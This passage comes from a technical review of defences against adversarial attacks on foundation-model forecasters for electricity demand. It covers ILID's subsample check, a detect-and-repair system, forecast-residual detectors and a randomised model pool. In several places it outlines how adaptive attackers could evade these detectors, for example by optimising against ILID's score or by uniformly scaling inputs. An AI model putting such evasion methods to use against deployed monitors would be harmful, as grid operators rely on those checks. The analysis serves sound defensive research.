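100 + 20 · sin(2πh / 24),

where h is the hour, so demand peaks at 120 at 6 a.m. and falls to 80 at 6 p.m. With a stride of 24, one subsample contains only the 6 a.m. readings, which are all 120, and another contains only the 6 p.m. readings, which are all 80. Both series are flat, and neither contains any trace of the daily cycle. In real data, the forecasts would reflect whatever remained, such as slow trends and noise, and could disagree without any attack.

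With a stride of 23, each reading comes one hour earlier in the day than the one before, so the subsample contains a false cycle that takes 23 days to repeat. A subsample needs more than two readings per cycle to follow it, which means a stride below 12 for a daily cycle in hourly data. If demand has both a morning and an evening peak, the stride should be below 6. The strides of 2 to 4 that Ma and colleagues used meet both conditions. Someone applying ILID to another series would first have to check its shortest important cycle.

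ILID can also keep a random share of the readings. A version that kept 153 of 256 readings (about 60%) missed 3.9% of attacks on TimesFM with the Illinois data, with a false positive rate of 1.9%. Random selection avoids always picking the same time of day, but it leaves uneven gaps that a forecasting model that assumes equal time steps will treat as equal.

### Passing the test on purpose

Ma and colleagues tested one attack they describe as adaptive. It changes only some of the readings, on the theory that ILID relies on perturbations that cover the whole window. *Temporally Sparse Attack for Fooling Large Language Models in Time Series Forecasting* (2025), which introduced the attack, reports that changing 10% of the readings is enough to do significant damage, but Ma and colleagues changed 40%. This raised TimesFM's mean absolute error on the Illinois data from 0.257 to 0.403, nearly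 as much as changing every reading did (0.425). With a stride of 4, ILID missed 1.0% of the sparse attacks and 1.9% of the ordinary ones, a difference of one window.

The sparse attack does not take ILID's score into account, so it is a static attack by the usual definition. An adaptive attacker with the model's parameters could look for a window x′ within the limit that minimises

‖f(x′) − t‖² + c · Σₖ max(τₖ − rₖ(x′), 0),

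where t is the forecast the attacker wants, rₖ is ILID's score at stride k, τₖ is the threshold for that stride, and c weights the penalty. Covering strides of 2, 3 and 4 together takes ten forecasts per step, one from the full window and nine from the subsamples. Selecting readings doesn't block the gradient, and TimesFM is public. Ma and colleagues report no attack of this kind.

Some attacks might not need a search. If an attacker raises every reading by 10% and the model's forecasts scale with its input, all the forecasts will be 10% too high, but the correlations between them won't change. Switching to Euclidean distance would hardly help, because the distance between subsample forecasts grows by only 10%. The change would be visible in the level of the series, which ILID does not check.

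Ma and colleagues rely on randomness to stop adaptive attackers. The defender can randomly choose the stride and which pairs of forecasts to compare. Four subsamples give six pairs, so there are 63 possible selections of one or more pairs. But the attacker doesn't have to guess the selection, because if all six correlations are above the threshold, the average of any selection is too. Varying the selection could be useful against static attacks, but using all six pairs did worst in the test. It missed 6.1% of attacks, compared with 0% to 2.4% for smaller selections.

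Ma and colleagues also make the random choice only once, during setup, and then keep it fixed, so an attacker can prepare for a small number of possible settings. Hussain and colleagues report that the random cut in Yang and colleagues' speech test failed against an attacker who prepared for several cuts. Nobody has shown that ILID fails in the same way, but the experiments so far give little reason to expect a different result.

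### Detection and repair in one system

*Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that uses an odd-even split as one of many signals. Five of the ILID researchers worked on it. The system runs at a local control centre, where it checks incoming electricity readings and tries to repair those it rejects so that forecasting can continue. A separate part uses a language model to audit equipment logs.

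The first check is a small classifier, attached to the forecasting model, that estimates the probability that a window is adversarial. If this score is below 0.5, the check ends. Otherwise the system smooths the window and scores it again. If the score is still 0.5 or more, the system splits the smoothed window into odd-numbered and even-numbered readings, adds zeros at the front of each half to restore the original length, and scores both. The zeros let a fixed-length model process the two halves, but they add an artificial jump to each series.

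Shi and colleagues treat an alarm that disappears after smoothing or splitting as evidence of an attack, because the transformation may have broken up the perturbation. Yet when both halves score below 0.5, the procedure passes on the sum of their scores. If a window first scored 0.9 and its halves score 0.1 each, it would leave this stage with a score of 0.2, although by their reasoning it now looks more suspicious. The system also passes on how many stages it ran, which may compensate for the low score.

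Six small networks, called agents, each assess a different kind of evidence. One uses the result of the checks above. Others use the time of day and season, the shape of the forecast, and how well the model can predict the end of the window from its beginning. The operator can make this last comparison without waiting for new readings, though an attacker may have altered both parts of the window. A seventh network, the coordinator, combines the six assessments and accepts or rejects the window.

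Shi and colleagues trained all seven together by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to rewards. The reward penalises missed attacks, false alarms and slow checks. The training data included attacked windows, so the detector lacks ILID's advantage of needing only clean data.

They tested it on the Illinois series and 11 related regional ones, on the Romanian data, and on individual customers' consumption. The two attacks were Liu and colleagues' method and GenIAS, a program that generates realistic anomalies. The best version, which used Time-LLM and a training algorithm called GRPO, had F1 scores between 0.920 and 1.000. With TimesFM instead, the F1 score under Liu and colleagues' attack was only about 0.78 to 0.79 on the Romanian and customer data. Half of the test windows were adversarial, so a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67.

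Shi and colleagues compared their method with only one outside method, TimeGPT's built-in anomaly detector, whose F1 score never exceeded 0.32. That detector detects unusual readings and was not designed for these attacks. A comparison with ILID would have been more informative.

They did compare different ways of combining the same evidence:

| Method | F1 score | False positives |
|---|---|---|
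| Majority vote | 0.875 | 10.8% |
| Logistic regression | 0.920 | 6.2% |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.951 | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 0.965 | 2.2% |

Most of the improvement over a majority vote comes from learning to weigh the evidence, and even the simpler methods do this well. Reinforcement learning adds 1.4 points to the F1 score of an ordinary neural network. If one window in 10,000 were adversarial, the best version, with a 2.2% false positive rate and a 96.2% detection rate, would raise about 229 false alarms for every correct one.

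For the repair, the system uses a wavelet transform, which separates a series into a slow trend and several bands of finer detail. It shrinks the detail values w in each band by a threshold λ,

w → sign(w) · max(|w| − λ, 0),

and puts the series back together. To choose λ for each band, it finds the most similar clean window in the same customer's history and picks the values that bring the repaired window closest to it. If even the most similar window is too different, the system makes no repair and falls back on a simple persistence forecast, which assumes that recent values will continue.

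Shi and colleagues measured how far a window was from the clean one using the relative squared error (RSE), the sum of squared differences divided by the clean window's variation around its average. Repair reduced the RSE by 35% to 83%, depending on the data and attack. But on the regional and Romanian data, the RSE after repair was still 1.58 to 1.92, worse than the score of 1 that a flat line at the clean window's average would get. It was far higher on the customer data, probably because the ratio becomes very large when the clean window barely varies.

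The same figures show that the attacks made large changes to the data. Before repair, Liu and colleagues' attack had an RSE of about 2.4 to 2.5 on the regional and Romanian data, so the perturbation was larger than the series' normal variation. GenIAS had an RSE of 9.5 to 11.5. The high detection rates may not hold for smaller changes.

Repair still improved the forecasts. On the regional data under Liu and colleagues' attack, it reduced the RSE between Time-LLM's forecast and its clean-window forecast from 0.83 to 0.42. For TimesFM, the RSE fell only from 0.66 to 0.59.

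Choosing thresholds for each window helped more than using any fixed filter. In the next table, "harm" is the share of repaired windows whose forecast error rose by more than 1%. The last three rows use the full method under different conditions.

| Repair | Reduction in RSE | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman smoother, a standard statistical filter | 35.8% | 10.8% |
| Wavelets with fixed thresholds | 42.6% | 8.1% |
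| Wavelets with thresholds for each window | 63.4% | 5.4% |
| Same, skipping windows with no close match | 61.8% | 2.1% |
| Full method after a seasonal shift | 42.8% | 8.4% |
| Full method on rare events | 29.4% | 9.7% |

The seasonal and rare-event results illustrate why time series are hard to filter. When demand changes for a genuine reason, the customer's history contains few similar windows, and the system repaired only 73% of rejected windows after a seasonal shift and 55% during rare events. These tests covered only the repair. Shi and colleagues designed the detector to cope with drift, but they don't report its false positive rates under the same conditions.

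The full process took 7.95 milliseconds on average and 14.50 at worst on a workstation with a powerful graphics card. Shi and colleagues use a limit of 16 milliseconds, taken from an industry standard for control messages. That limit includes the time to send the message, so the slowest case leaves 1.5 milliseconds for transmission.

The threat model assumes an attacker who knows how the defence works but not its exact settings. Neither attack in the tests uses that knowledge.

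### Comparing forecasts with new readings

Anand and colleagues' detector, from June 2026, checks each new reading against TimesFM's forecast of it, so it needs no subsamples. Before moving to a power network, they tested it on a simulated weight on a spring with three sensors. There, the detector needed only 20 clean readings per sensor to learn the usual forecast errors, and it raised false alarms 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.8% for a conventional detector based on the equations of motion. When an attacker replayed old readings, the TimesFM detector raised continuous alarms, but only from 20 steps after the replay began. The conventional detector raised an alarm for just three steps.

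The detector does not add a reading to TimesFM's window while an alarm is active, to keep false readings out of later forecasts. After a genuine change, this could cause repeated false alarms. If a series jumps from 10 to 20 and stays there, the first reading of 20 raises an alarm and is left out of the window. The next forecast is still close to 10, so the next reading raises another alarm. As Anand and colleagues describe the procedure, the alarms would continue until someone intervened.

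For their main results, Anand and colleagues assume that the attacker knows about the conventional detector but not the one based on TimesFM. They also ran a test they call preliminary, with ten trials and one sensor, in which the attacker could query the TimesFM detector and tried to pass both. The attacker's average effect on the estimated state of the system fell from 0.637 to 0.007. This is encouraging, but the search took only 20 steps, started from an attack designed for the conventional detector, and scaled the result down until it passed. A longer search might find a more damaging attack.

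*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* instead assumes an attacker who knows the forecaster, the detector and its threshold. A model with a 12-hour horizon forecasts each hour 12 times before it arrives, and the paper's detector can average these forecasts and compare the result with the reading. The attacker changes the input step by step in the direction that most increases the forecast error, checks the detector's score after each step, and stops just before an alarm, so the attack always passes the detector it was checked against.

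This simple search could miss worse attacks because it stops at the threshold instead of trying another direction. Training the forecaster on such attacks reduced its mean absolute error under attack by up to 10%. The same search would work against ILID if it used ILID's score instead of the detector's.

### Changing the forecaster between queries

A moving-target defence keeps a pool of slightly different models and answers each query with a random selection of them, so an attacker cannot tune a perturbation to one model. Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (2026) applied this defence to forecasting in *MorphStrata*. They trained one network, made copies of it, and added random noise to the weights of a single component in each copy, such as its attention layers or its output layer. They then trained the copies further on adversarial examples. For each forecast, the system averages the outputs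 of a few randomly chosen copies.

They compared this with an older method that adds noise to all the weights. The table shows the RMSE at ε = 0.5. Readings run from 0 to 1, so the attacker could change each one by half its range.

| Series and attack | No defence | Noise in all weights | Noise in one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household appliances, BIM | 3.865 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Household appliances, FGSM | 0.107 | 0.084 | 0.081 |
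| Electricity load, BIM | 0.396 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| Weather, PGD | 0.434 | 0.157 | 0.165 |
| Weather, FGSM | 0.159 | 0.072 | 0.303 |

In the first row, both methods reduce the error by 98%. On the weather data under FGSM, noise in one component nearly doubled the error compared with no defence.

It is also unclear how much the random selection contributes, because the table compares copies that had adversarial training with an undefended model that did not. A single model with adversarial training would have been the right comparison. Preparing the pool took 6 to 91 times as long as training the original model.

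The appliance results are suspiciously stable. Under BIM, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the error of the copies with noise in one component from 0.0781 to 0.0786. An attack with five times the perturbation limit should do noticeably more damage. Perhaps it failed to find good perturbations for the defended models, or perhaps those models' forecasts had come to depend little on the input, which would make them hard to attack but also not very useful. Errors on unaltered data would help distinguish these explanations, but the results tables give only errors under attack.

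Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the defence worked better when the copies' weights differed more, but copies with different weights can still behave alike. On the appliance data, copies with noise in one component were 9% to 34% farther apart in their weights than copies with noise in all weights, depending on the attack, yet the errors of the best and worst of them were within about 2% of each other. If the copies make nearly the same forecasts, a perturbation that works on one will probably work on the next, as happened with MagNet's randomly chosen autoencoders. An attacker could also average the gradients over the whole pool, but Bhardwaj and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work.
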